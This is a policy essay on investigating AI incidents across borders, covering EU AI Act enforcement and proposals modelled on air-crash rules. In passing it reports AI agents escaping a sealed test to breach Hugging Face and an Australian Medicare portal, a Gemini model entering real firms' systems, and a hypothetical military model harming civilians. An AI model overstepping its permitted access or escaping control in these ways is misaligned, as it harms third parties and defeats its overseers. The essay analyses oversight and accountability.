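A panel of 60 outside scientists can issue an alert about an AI model to the European Commission by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request changes. The Commission doesn't have to do any of this, but officials who ignored an alert would have to explain why.

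After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* sets out, the Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence so far suggests a breach of the Act. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing information, access or measures. The developer first gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

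### The first requests

The Commission received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules, and it also questioned some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that officials wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

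Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's breaches before telling the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Australia did not hear about its own breach until September. The difference may show how much the prospect of enforcement speeds up disclosure, although OpenAI says it found the Medicare access only when it searched its records after the Hugging Face breach.

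In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to the same report, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified the report. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the requests to developers asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of.

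On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had begun evaluating either company's models. As Arab 48 points out, a request for information does not mean that the company has done anything wrong.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

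The Commission has strong powers, but they might not cover the models involved in the incident. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it was running a sealed test and never meant its agents to reach the real world. The Commission could reply that the conditions became real when the agents got into Hugging Face, whatever OpenAI had intended.

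Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the rules don't apply to the testing phase and leave Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (both views reported in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Hugging Face is an American company, so the Commission might have to show how the breach affected Europe, for example through the many European developers who use the site.

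The Commission's case is probably stronger for models already on sale. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had placed that model on the European market by July, it had duties to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the Commission could ask whether the attack revealed a breach of those duties. The case is harder to make for the unreleased model that ran the other agents. Virkkunen argues that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, but only the EU's courts can settle whether it does.

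*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Google has also admitted that a Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. If the testing exclusion covers such events, the only public body outside the United States with strong powers over these developers can't fully investigate the most common kind of incident in 2026.

### Leverage and its limits

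The Commission's leverage comes from access to the European market. Before August, it had to rely on developers' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to a similar offer. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos by then. Now a developer that refuses to give the Commission access to a model risks a fine and, eventually, the loss of its European customers.

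The Commission can investigate without Washington's help, but it would struggle if Washington actively opposed it. The June export controls on Anthropic would have applied to the Commission's testers. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to test Mythos after those orders, and an EU official admitted that the same problem could arise again. A developer might then have to choose between a European fine for refusing access and American criminal penalties for granting it.

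Most of the evidence is also in the United States. Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a developer's offices in San Francisco and search its records. A fine for an incomplete answer deters a company only if someone might notice the omission. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission has launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers and says it can interview staff. These should help, but an American employee has little protection if her government regards what she knows as a security secret.

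The AI Office is small for its workload. Reports put its staff at about 125 to 140, and Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, says 40 work on AI safety. The Commission announced 38 extra posts in July. Even so, the whole office has fewer than half as many people as the NTSB, and it also handles copyright, deepfakes and many other issues. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the office shares enforcement with national authorities, and warn that AI agents blur the line between their roles and may delay a response.

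American trade pressure may discourage the Commission from using its powers even when it has the evidence. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million competition fine on Google in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Forcing a developer to withdraw a model would also hurt the European businesses that use it, so the developer may doubt that the Commission would ever do it.

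### Europe's own conflicts of interest

The Commission wants European AI companies to succeed. Virkkunen's title includes "Technological Sovereignty", which in practice means making Europe less dependent on American and Chinese technology. She is therefore in charge of both promoting and policing an industry, as the FAA was when it was lenient about the DC-10. AP describes record European investment in AI infrastructure alongside the new enforcement.

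For now this conflict matters mostly for France's Mistral, since Europe has no developer at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic. It would become much worse if the EU built the publicly funded "CERN for AI" that Benifei suggested, named after the European physics laboratory. The Commission might then have to investigate a system it had funded. The same ambition could also make the Commission too harsh on American companies, although the large study of European merger decisions found no such bias against foreign buyers.

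The Commission is also the regulator whose rules may have failed. Regnier has called the Act "fully fit for purpose", so an investigator who concluded that the testing exclusion had helped cause an incident would contradict her employer. Benifei has asked the Commission to guarantee the AI Office operational independence, which would help with this problem more than with the trade pressure.

These are also enforcement investigations, and the procedural rules protect developers' business secrets. The Act doesn't require a public report on what caused an incident. It also gives affected states outside the EU no right to information, so Australia would depend on the Commission choosing to share what it learned.

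### When someone else collects the facts

Even a body with full power to decide may depend on others to find out what happened. Elena Carletti, Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez analyse this problem in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (2021). In their model, a central supervisor makes all the decisions about banks, but local supervisors collect the information. The central supervisor is stricter and would intervene at some banks that the local supervisors would leave alone. The local supervisors know this, so they have less reason to look for problems.

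Suppose that a local supervisor can inspect a bank at a cost of 0.5. There is a 10% chance that the bank is failing, in which case both supervisors want to intervene, and the local one values this at 10. There is a 20% chance that the bank is merely weak. The central supervisor would intervene there too, but the local supervisor would count that as a loss of 4, perhaps because of local jobs. Without an inspection, nobody intervenes. (The numbers are invented, and the paper's own model is more general.)

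| Value to the local supervisor | It makes the decision | The central supervisor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention if the bank is failing | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Intervention if the bank is weak | None takes place | 0.2 × −4 = −0.8 |
| Cost of inspecting | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0.5, so it inspects | −0.3, so it doesn't |

The stricter supervisor ends up never intervening, even at failing banks that both supervisors would want to deal with. If they disagreed half as much, so that the local supervisor lost only 2 from intervention at a weak bank, the total would be 0.1 and the local supervisor would still inspect.

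Carletti and her co-authors also identify an opposing effect, in which banks take fewer risks because they expect stricter treatment, as long as the central supervisor still gets enough information to act. Moving decisions to the centre can therefore make banks safer or riskier, depending on which effect is larger. Letting the central supervisor collect the information itself avoids the problem, if the supervisor can afford to do so.

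The euro area has used a mixed arrangement since November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the largest banks. Teams of ECB and national staff supervise each bank together, usually led by someone from outside the bank's home country. In 2016 the EU's Court of Auditors found that the ECB still relied heavily on inspectors appointed by national authorities and had too little control over who joined the inspection teams.

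*Supranational Supervision* (2022), by Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig, found that the ECB was still stricter than national supervisors. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against loans to the same company than banks under a local supervisor did. Local supervisors had also favoured larger banks, and the ECB largely ended this. But the banks' own risk models became less informative under central supervision, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that the ECB did not directly supervise. The loss of information fits the model's prediction, though it could also have come from applying one standard method to very different banks.

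In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (2020), Carlo Altavilla and colleagues examined loan records from 15 European countries and found that banks supervised by the ECB lent less to very risky companies and more to sound ones. They attributed this mainly to the ECB having more and better staff, and found less support for the idea that a supranational supervisor has better incentives. Some of the researchers worked for the ECB, so they were assessing their own employer. Still, the finding suggests that hiring more engineers might help the AI Office as much as making it more independent.

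The Commission is in a weaker position than the ECB because no American agency has to help it. It gets most of its facts from the developer, which has an even stronger reason not to look for problems than a local bank supervisor does. Every incident OpenAI finds as it searches its own records could now contribute to a European fine. Lower fines for companies that search thoroughly and report what they find would reduce this problem.

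If the Commission instead relied on the US government for its facts, it could do little to correct that government's bias. In the model of candour, a foreign inquiry gave the home government a reason to disclose the finding only because the inquiry might discover it independently. An inquiry that sees only what the home government hands over cannot do that, so the government does not disclose the finding.

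### Chernobyl, Korean Air and Covid-19

International bodies have several times had to investigate a disaster when one state held the crucial evidence. After the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet experts presented a long account of the accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's safety advisers relied on that account for their September report, which put most of the blame on the operators for breaking safety rules during a test.

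In 1992 the advisers published a revised report, drawing partly on a Soviet commission's findings from the year before. They gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Its control rods, which were meant to stop the reaction, could briefly intensify it as they entered the core. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983. The advisers also withdrew some of the accusations against the operators, because some of what they were accused of had not been against the rules at the time. The advisers still criticised the operators and the poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

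The first Soviet account was long, technical and frank about some of the reactor's weaknesses, which probably made the rest more convincing. But it blamed the operators, which was convenient for the state because other reactors of the same design were still running. A home government whose agencies use a faulty AI model would have a similar reason to blame an incident on how a test was set up.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed far off course into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, investigated without the flight recorders. In December it reported that it had found no sign that the crew knew they were off course. It suggested that they had either left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading or entered their starting position wrongly, but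 could not establish which.

Soviet divers had already recovered the recorders when ICAO published its first report, but the Soviet leadership kept this secret. Russia released the tapes only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and ICAO published a second report in 1993. The recorders confirmed that the autopilot had been holding a constant heading, so the first report had been broadly right about the crew. Its investigators had used radar and radio records from other countries and simulated the flight. Investigators of an AI incident would have fewer substitutes if the developer withheld its logs, because outsiders may see only the agent's last few steps.

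The origin of Covid-19 is still unresolved. In early 2021 a team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in Wuhan, partly in quarantine, and wrote a joint report with Chinese scientists. The report called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". When it came out, the WHO's director-general said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed further investigation.

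The WHO then set up a standing group of experts from many countries, which reported in June 2025. The group thought most of the available evidence pointed to a virus that had passed from animals to people, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak. China had not provided genetic sequences from hundreds of early patients, enough detail about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China said it had cooperated fully. The group was more independent than the joint team, but it couldn't reach a firmer conclusion without that data.

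The Soviet evidence emerged after years of political change that no investigator could have planned for, and China's data may never emerge. In all three cases the international body could not force the state that held the evidence to release it. The Commission can fine a company that does business in Europe, but it would be in much the same position as the WHO if the home government classified the logs or took over the model for its own use.

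### Auditing governments instead of incidents

An international body that can't investigate an incident might still check whether the home government can. ICAO has done this in aviation since 1999 through a compulsory audit programme. Its auditors examine a country's laws and how its inspectors are trained and do their work. The audit also covers accident investigation, including whether the investigators are independent of the aviation regulator. A similar audit of the United States in early 2026, months before the Hugging Face breach, would have found that no agency had the job of investigating AI incidents.

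ICAO has no power to ground an airline, so it relies on other countries to act on its audits. In 2015 it publicly flagged a serious safety concern about Thailand. Japan and South Korea then blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and Thailand reorganised its aviation regulator. ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

An audit can easily miss favouritism, because it mostly checks whether the right laws, staff and procedures exist. South Korea received one of the world's highest scores in 2008, yet its crash investigators still belonged to the transport ministry at the time of the Jeju Air crash. The United States had also scored well before the FAA's failures over the 737 MAX.

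*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and others, adapts this approach to AI. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, according to how well they oversee AI. Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and would stop exporting chips and other essential inputs to them. Each government would still supervise its own developers, so it wouldn't have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors. That makes the plan easier to accept, but it also leaves the home government in control of any incident inquiry.

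*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would monitor countries' rules and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Only countries with an approved system could import the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that these chips are easier to control than nuclear materials because, for many steps in the supply chain, only one to three companies in the world can do the work.

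Both plans would put far more pressure on most countries than on the United States. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the US government already controls their export, so it would not fear a threat to withhold them. The Netherlands and Taiwan could apply some pressure through the machines and factories that make the chips, but both depend on the United States for their defence. The EU is already nervous about fining American AI companies, so few countries would ban American AI.

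Belfield's agency would also promote AI research and share its benefits, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. That would encourage countries to join, but it would also give the agency some reason to play down AI's failures. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, lists investigation as one of four separate roles a new AI institution could take, and warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist. It would be wise to keep the investigators separate from the promoters from the start.

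The United States and China have agreed to a much more modest arrangement, with a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The US government announced both after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be very valuable in a crisis, for example if an American AI agent got into a Chinese military network and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was under attack.

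But nothing announced so far would let either country inspect the other's models or logs, and the channel has no joint investigators and no commitment to publish findings. It also excludes all other countries, including Australia. Five months after Chernobyl, governments agreed a treaty that requires a country to notify others if a nuclear accident could send radiation across their borders. A similar treaty for AI would have required the US government to tell Australia about the Medicare breach only if it knew about the breach, and no federal law required OpenAI to report it.

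## Could several states share one AI investigation, as they do after air crashes?

The channel between Washington and Beijing lets the two governments talk about an AI incident, but doesn't let either examine the evidence. For decades, investigators from several countries have worked on the same air crashes, even when some of those countries were on bad terms. Their rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where the aircraft was designed is in much the same position as an AI developer's home government. Under Annex 13, it takes part in the investigation, but by default it doesn't lead.

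### How Annex 13 divides the work

Under the current edition of ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the state where an aircraft crashes (the "state of occurrence") must quickly notify the state where the aircraft is registered, the airline's home state if that is different, and the states responsible for the aircraft's design and manufacture. It must send the notice even if some details are missing. If the state of occurrence doesn't know about a serious incident on its own territory, the state of registry or the airline's home state must tell it.

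After an air crash, the state where it happened leads the investigation. It protects the wreckage and appoints an investigator-in-charge, who controls all the evidence, including the flight recorders. Every state must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulators and of anyone else who could interfere. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings about blame must be separate.

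Each of the other states may send an accredited representative to take part in the investigation on its behalf. The manufacturer can propose advisers for the design state's representative, so Boeing's engineers attend as part of the American team. Representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. They must share what they know, and they may not reveal findings without the lead state's consent. A state whose only connection is that its citizens died or were badly hurt may send an expert to visit the site and follow the investigation's progress, but that expert sees only the facts that the lead state has approved for release.

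The state where a crash happens may delegate all or part of the investigation to another state or a regional body, if both agree. A state that takes on the whole investigation also issues the final report. If the state where the crash happened does nothing, other states can ask to take over. They should go ahead if they get no reply within 30 days, though doing so doesn't entitle them to the wreckage. When a crash happens outside any country's territory, the state where the aircraft is registered leads the investigation.

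Finally, the lead state sends a draft report to the states involved, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The lead state must either change the draft to reflect a comment or, if the commenting state wishes, attach the comment to the report, but no other state can veto the report. The lead state should publish within 12 months of the crash if it can, and otherwise issue a public progress statement on each anniversary. ICAO can't fine a government that breaks these rules, and governments may formally declare that they depart from them.

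The annex has grown to cover events that resemble AI incidents more closely. A 1992 amendment required states to notify one another of serious incidents (near-accidents) and to investigate them, according to *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2025) by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Since 26 November 2026 the annex has also applied to many remotely piloted aircraft. The evidence for these includes the remote pilot's control station and the data link, which may be in a different country from the wreckage.

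### Four crashes

| Flight | What happened | Who led | Time to final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgyptAir 990 (1999) | Boeing 767 crashed into the Atlantic off the US coast, killing 217 | United States, delegated by Egypt | 28 months |
| Malaysia Airlines 17 (2014) | A missile brought down a Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 | Netherlands, delegated by Ukraine | 15 months |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 (2019) | Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 | Ethiopia | 45 months |
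| Ukraine International 752 (2020) | Iranian forces shot down a Boeing 737 near Tehran, killing 176 | Iran | 14 months |

Ethiopia led the investigation into the crash of an American-built aircraft, although the United States had far more expertise. Ethiopia lacked the equipment to read the flight recorders, so it sent them to France's accident investigators and kept the lead. An affected state can therefore get technical help from another state without giving up control of the investigation.

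All three countries agreed that the 737 MAX's software had repeatedly pushed the nose down, but disagreed about much of the rest. Ethiopia's report blamed an electrical fault for the false sensor reading that set off the software. The American NTSB thought something, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. American and French investigators also said the report paid too little attention to how the pilots had responded. Ethiopia's report linked to an outdated version of the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB published the current ones itself, and the French published theirs soon afterwards.

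Each country had something at stake. Ethiopia's government owned the airline, and its investigators belonged to the transport ministry. A finding that blamed the pilots would help Boeing, an American company. French industry helped to make the engines, but France is also home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. In 2019, long before the final report, the NTSB had nevertheless criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. Readers can't settle every disagreement from the published comments, but they can see exactly what the disagreements are, which was impossible with Australia's secret report on the Medicare breach.

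EgyptAir 990 crashed in international waters, so Egypt, as the state of registry, was entitled to lead the investigation. It delegated it to the NTSB, which had the ships, laboratories and staff to recover and study the wreckage. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but did not establish why he made them. Egypt rejected this conclusion and blamed a mechanical failure in the tail. The NTSB had tested such failures and found that none matched the recorded flight.

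The American finding was probably right, but it also cleared an American manufacturer and blamed an employee of Egypt's state airline. Egypt had consented at the start but did not accept the result. An affected state that delegated an AI investigation to the developer's home government would run the same risk, and would find the result harder to check because that government would also hold the evidence.

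Ukraine had several reasons not to lead the investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight 17. It was at war with the separatists suspected of shooting down the plane, and its officials had left the airspace open to airliners. Within a week it delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens. The Dutch Safety Board found that a Russian-made Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft, and that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close the airspace. Delegation worked well here because a Ukrainian investigator would have found it hard to publish a conclusion that could embarrass Ukraine.

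The Netherlands was not neutral, given its losses, and Russia rejected important parts of the report even though Russian experts had taken part. Fighting also kept Dutch investigators away from the wreckage for months. The safety report did not say who had fired the missile. Five countries investigated that question in a separate criminal inquiry, and a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022.

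Iran led the investigation of Ukraine International flight 752 even though its own forces had shot the plane down. It denied responsibility for three days, and about six months passed before French investigators could read the recorders. In its final report, Iran blamed a misaligned air-defence radar and a series of human errors. Canada had lost 55 citizens, which gave it only weak rights in the investigation. It objected that the report gave little evidence for this account and did not explain why Iran had left its airspace open. The current annex would still let Iran lead. It requires an investigator to be independent of regulators and others who could interfere, but it doesn't require a state to hand over an investigation of its own military.

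### Borrowing the rules for AI

Most proposals to learn from aviation concern how one country should investigate. *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (Chatzipanagiotis, 2026) recommends separating incident reports from liability and using independent investigators, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). Gardhouse and colleagues note that current EU law instead makes providers investigate their own incidents, and doesn't specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find. In aviation, the manufacturer advises the investigators but doesn't run the investigation.

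Other proposals do cover cooperation between states. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends standard procedures for joint investigations and for collecting evidence across borders, citing the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a model. That convention lets one country ask another to preserve computer data quickly, but only for a criminal investigation, and Australian police had not opened one into the Medicare breach. A safety investigator would need a similar power that didn't require a suspected crime. *Physical AI* (2026) argues for compatible investigation procedures and safety evidence instead of identical laws. Annex 13 works roughly this way, since Ethiopia and the United States have very different legal systems but recognise the same roles.

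Those roles translate fairly easily to AI.

| Role in aviation | Closest equivalent for AI | In the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | State whose people or systems the incident harmed or reached | Australia |
| State of registry or operator | State where the organisation running the model is based | United States |
| State of design or manufacture | Developer's home state | United States |

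The location of an AI incident is harder to define than that of an air crash. An agent may run on servers in one country and break into a website in a second, exposing the records of people in a third. If governments decided that such an incident had no clear location, a direct copy of Annex 13 would give the lead to the equivalent of the state of registry, which is often the developer's home. An adapted rule should instead locate the incident wherever it did damage or got past a system's protections. If that happened in several countries, they could have a week to choose a lead. If they failed to agree, the country with the most serious harm would lead.

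The location of the evidence is a bigger problem. A state of occurrence usually has the wreckage, so Annex 13 mostly gets the state that holds the evidence to let others see it. With AI, the developer usually has the evidence, so the home government would have to give something up under a rule that let Australia lead. Annex 13 does require any state to supply relevant information it has if the lead state asks, but the US government doesn't have OpenAI's logs. The home government would therefore have to pass a law making developers preserve evidence and give it to a foreign lead investigator.

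Some evidence can't safely leave the developer's premises. A stolen copy of a frontier model's weights could be worth billions of dollars, and a locked-down model may be dangerous to move. Investigators would have to travel to the model, whereas Ethiopia could send its flight recorders to Paris. They could work on an isolated computer, with the developer's staff operating the model and a representative from another country recording every query and answer. A digital fingerprint of the model, taken soon after the incident, would let them check that the company had not since replaced it.

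A home government will also want to keep classified capabilities secret, especially from rivals. Annex 13 gives states different levels of access, and an AI investigation could do the same. An affected state that the home government trusts could have a fully accredited representative. A rival could receive the final report and all the evidence about its own damaged systems, but no access to the weights. This is unequal, and the rival may reject the findings, as Russia did after flight 17. But the United States would never consent to a rule that gave China full access to American models.

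### Who has the skills?

Most affected states don't have enough experts to lead a technical AI investigation alone. They could get help from the international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members, including Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU. Members have carried out several rounds of joint testing. In the round published in July 2025, they tested in several languages whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. The American and British institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

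This experience would help reconstruct an incident, because testers in different countries have to agree on settings and methods before they can compare results. But there is no public sign that the institutes have investigated a real incident together. Many of them also work inside ministries that promote AI, and may have tested the model before it failed. They would be better suited to running tests for an investigation than to leading it, much as the French investigators read the flight recorders for Ethiopia without taking over the case.

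An affected state also has to hear about the incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that rules were missing most often for serious incident reporting, where 78 of 105 entries recorded no rule. Australia had 45 relevant provisions on AI governance, but only two on reporting incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise identifies incident reporting and cross-border exercises as relatively weak areas. It points to a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 that tested how countries would share information and move staff in a health emergency. A similar exercise for AI could show whether an Australian investigator would get access to an American developer.

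### The Medicare breach under adapted rules

Governments would first have to decide whether the Medicare breach was serious enough for an international response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for such decisions and tests them on ten real and constructed incidents. Under its framework, a developer's loss of control over its model triggers an international response even if nobody has been harmed yet. But one test case, in which an autonomous agent pursued the wrong goals, only reached "alert", meaning that countries should share information or offer help. The Medicare breach could fall into either category. The adapted rules should cover both, as Annex 13 covers near-accidents.

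OpenAI would have had to notify the US and Australian governments as soon as it found the breach. Annex 13 requires notification without delay even when details are missing, so the company could not have waited to learn more, as it did.

Australia would lead, because the agent got into an Australian system. Its investigator would have to be independent of Services Australia, which ran the portal, of the cybersecurity agencies, and of the future AI regulator. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates accidents separately from the transport regulators, is a good example. Australia could delegate the laboratory work to an institute in, say, Japan or Singapore, if that institute had not tested the same model. It should not delegate the whole investigation to the United States, because that would return the lead to OpenAI's home government.

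The United States would send an accredited representative, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. Until Congress creates an investigation board, the representative would probably come from CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department. The department's conflicts of interest would matter less than if it led the investigation, because its representative could argue for a lenient finding but could not write the findings. Other countries could send representatives if the same agents had reached their systems.

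*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools. For the Medicare breach, OpenAI would need to preserve:

- the exact version of the model, even if the company had since retired it
- the agent's instructions and a full record of its actions and reasoning
- the software and network settings that let it reach the portal
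- internal messages showing when staff noticed the breach and who decided when to report it

Services Australia would have to keep its access logs, its correspondence, and a copy of the portal's code and settings from before anyone fixed the weakness. Both sides would have reason to alter or delete evidence. The EU's AI Act has a useful rule, quoted in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. A provider must tell the authorities before altering an AI system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The investigators would need an exception for urgent repairs, as long as someone had made a complete copy first.

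Australia would aim to publish the basic facts within 30 days, as Annex 13 recommends for accidents that attract a lot of public attention. For AI, the deadlines should run from the day the affected state learns of the incident, because Australia heard nothing for 83 days. If they ran from OpenAI's email of 10 September 2026, the final report would be due by 10 September 2027. Australia would have to send out the draft by 12 July to allow 60 days for comments.

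The US government would comment on the draft and could pass on OpenAI's views. The US government and OpenAI might both stress the portal's poor configuration, while Services Australia would probably stress the agent's behaviour. Both accounts may be partly true. If Australia rejected an American comment, it would have to offer to print it with the report. It would also have to publish the report itself, not just the recommendations.

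Washington might prefer to lead the investigation and invite Australia to send a representative. The model of candour suggests that the terms of that invitation would matter a great deal. When all the harm fell abroad, publishing required a 0.75 chance of exposure, and domestic pressure created only a 0.15 chance. The Australian representative would therefore need a better than 0.7 chance of exposing the finding independently.

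Suppose the representative sees all the logs and has a 0.9 chance of discovering the truth. Under Annex 13, she may not reveal it without the lead state's consent. If that leaves a 0.3 chance that the truth gets out through her, the total chance of exposure is 1 − (0.85 × 0.7), or about 0.41, and the home government stays quiet. If she can always publish what she finds, the total rises to 1 − (0.85 × 0.1), or about 0.92, and the home government does better to disclose.

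Annex 13, which governs air crash investigations, gives participating states limited freedom to publish their own views. They can have their comments attached to the lead state's final report. If the lead state publishes nothing, they can ask its permission to release their own statement on the safety issues, and may go ahead if they get no answer within 30 days. But the lead state can refuse. An AI agreement should remove that power, at least after a fixed period and with protection for genuine secrets.

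### A harder case

Suppose the US military uses an American company's model to manage supplies for its overseas bases. After an update, the model begins sending false orders to civilian transport systems. A crane in a Japanese port moves without warning and kills a worker. Freight trains stop across part of Germany. In Djibouti, a hospital runs out of fuel for its generators because the model has diverted a delivery. The US government is the developer's home government, and its military is also the model's operator.

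The three countries would first have to discover that their problems were connected. Each would see a local fault, and only the US military and perhaps the developer could see all three. Gomez and colleagues propose, as one of their criteria, grouping incidents with the same underlying cause and assessing them together. But their framework leaves existing legal exclusions in place, so their own test case about military targeting was excluded before they could assess its severity. The Chicago Convention similarly excludes military aircraft.

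A better rule might be for an AI agreement to cover any incident that harms civilians or civilian systems, whoever was running the model, and to leave out failures that affect only the military itself. Annex 13 similarly applied to the crashes of flights 17 and 752 because the aircraft were civilian, even though military missiles destroyed them.

Japan would lead, since it had the only known death. Germany, Djibouti and the United States would send representatives, and the American representative would bring advisers from the military and the developer. Investigators could examine the port, the railways and the hospital without American permission. They could establish which orders arrived, where they came from and why the civilian systems executed them. This part of the report should be public.

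The model and its military logs would need a different arrangement. A few Japanese and German investigators with American security clearances could examine them at a US site. Washington would be unlikely to show classified logs to Djibouti's officials, because Djibouti also hosts a Chinese military base. Annex 13 lets states choose technical advisers from any source. Djibouti could nominate, for example, a French expert whom Washington was willing to clear. That expert couldn't pass on secrets, but could tell Djibouti whether the public report was consistent with them.

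Allies sometimes share investigations in this way. In 1998 an American military jet on a training flight cut the cable of a ski lift near Cavalese, Italy, killing 20 people. Italian air force officers took part in the US Marine Corps' investigation, which concluded within six weeks that the crew had flown too low and too fast. But a member of the crew had destroyed a video recorded on the flight, and an American military court later acquitted the pilot of manslaughter. Italy got a frank account of the cause but had no control over the evidence or the trial.

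Washington might refuse to let anyone examine the model. Technical tools would not help much. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling deployed AI models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Japan would then have to publish whatever it could establish without the logs. Like Iran's report on flight 752, its report might explain what happened much better than why, though Japan's investigators would want to know the cause.

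The host countries would have strong leverage, because the US military needs their permission for its bases and their cooperation to use local ports and railways. Japan and Germany could require access to evidence from any incident as a condition of letting the military connect its models to civilian systems. They would have to agree on this in advance, because after a death both governments would be under pressure to protect the alliance. Djibouti depends heavily on income from foreign bases, so it would gain the most from negotiating with the other two.

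### Secrecy, speed and refusal

Developers and governments will object that every additional investigator could leak evidence. The risk does grow with the number of countries, but only a few investigators need to see the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some members of an audit team could read it on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. Someone would have to check the summary, since the model that METR and Redwood used made mistakes. Regulators could receive the complete report and the public a redacted one.

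Investigators can also do their work without many of the developer's secrets. To explain the Medicare breach, Australia would need to know what the agent was trying to do, what stopped it from recognising a limit and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. It probably wouldn't need a copy of the weights or a full account of how OpenAI trained the model. If the investigators needed something more sensitive, they could ask for it and record any refusal in the report. Too much secrecy is also bad for the developer, since foreign governments may assume the worst about a model that nobody is allowed to examine.

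The time these investigations take is harder to defend. None of the four crash investigations finished within a year, and the Ethiopian one took almost four years. A developer may release several new models in that time, so the final report could describe a system that nobody uses. Involving more countries also means more translation, travel and rounds of comments.

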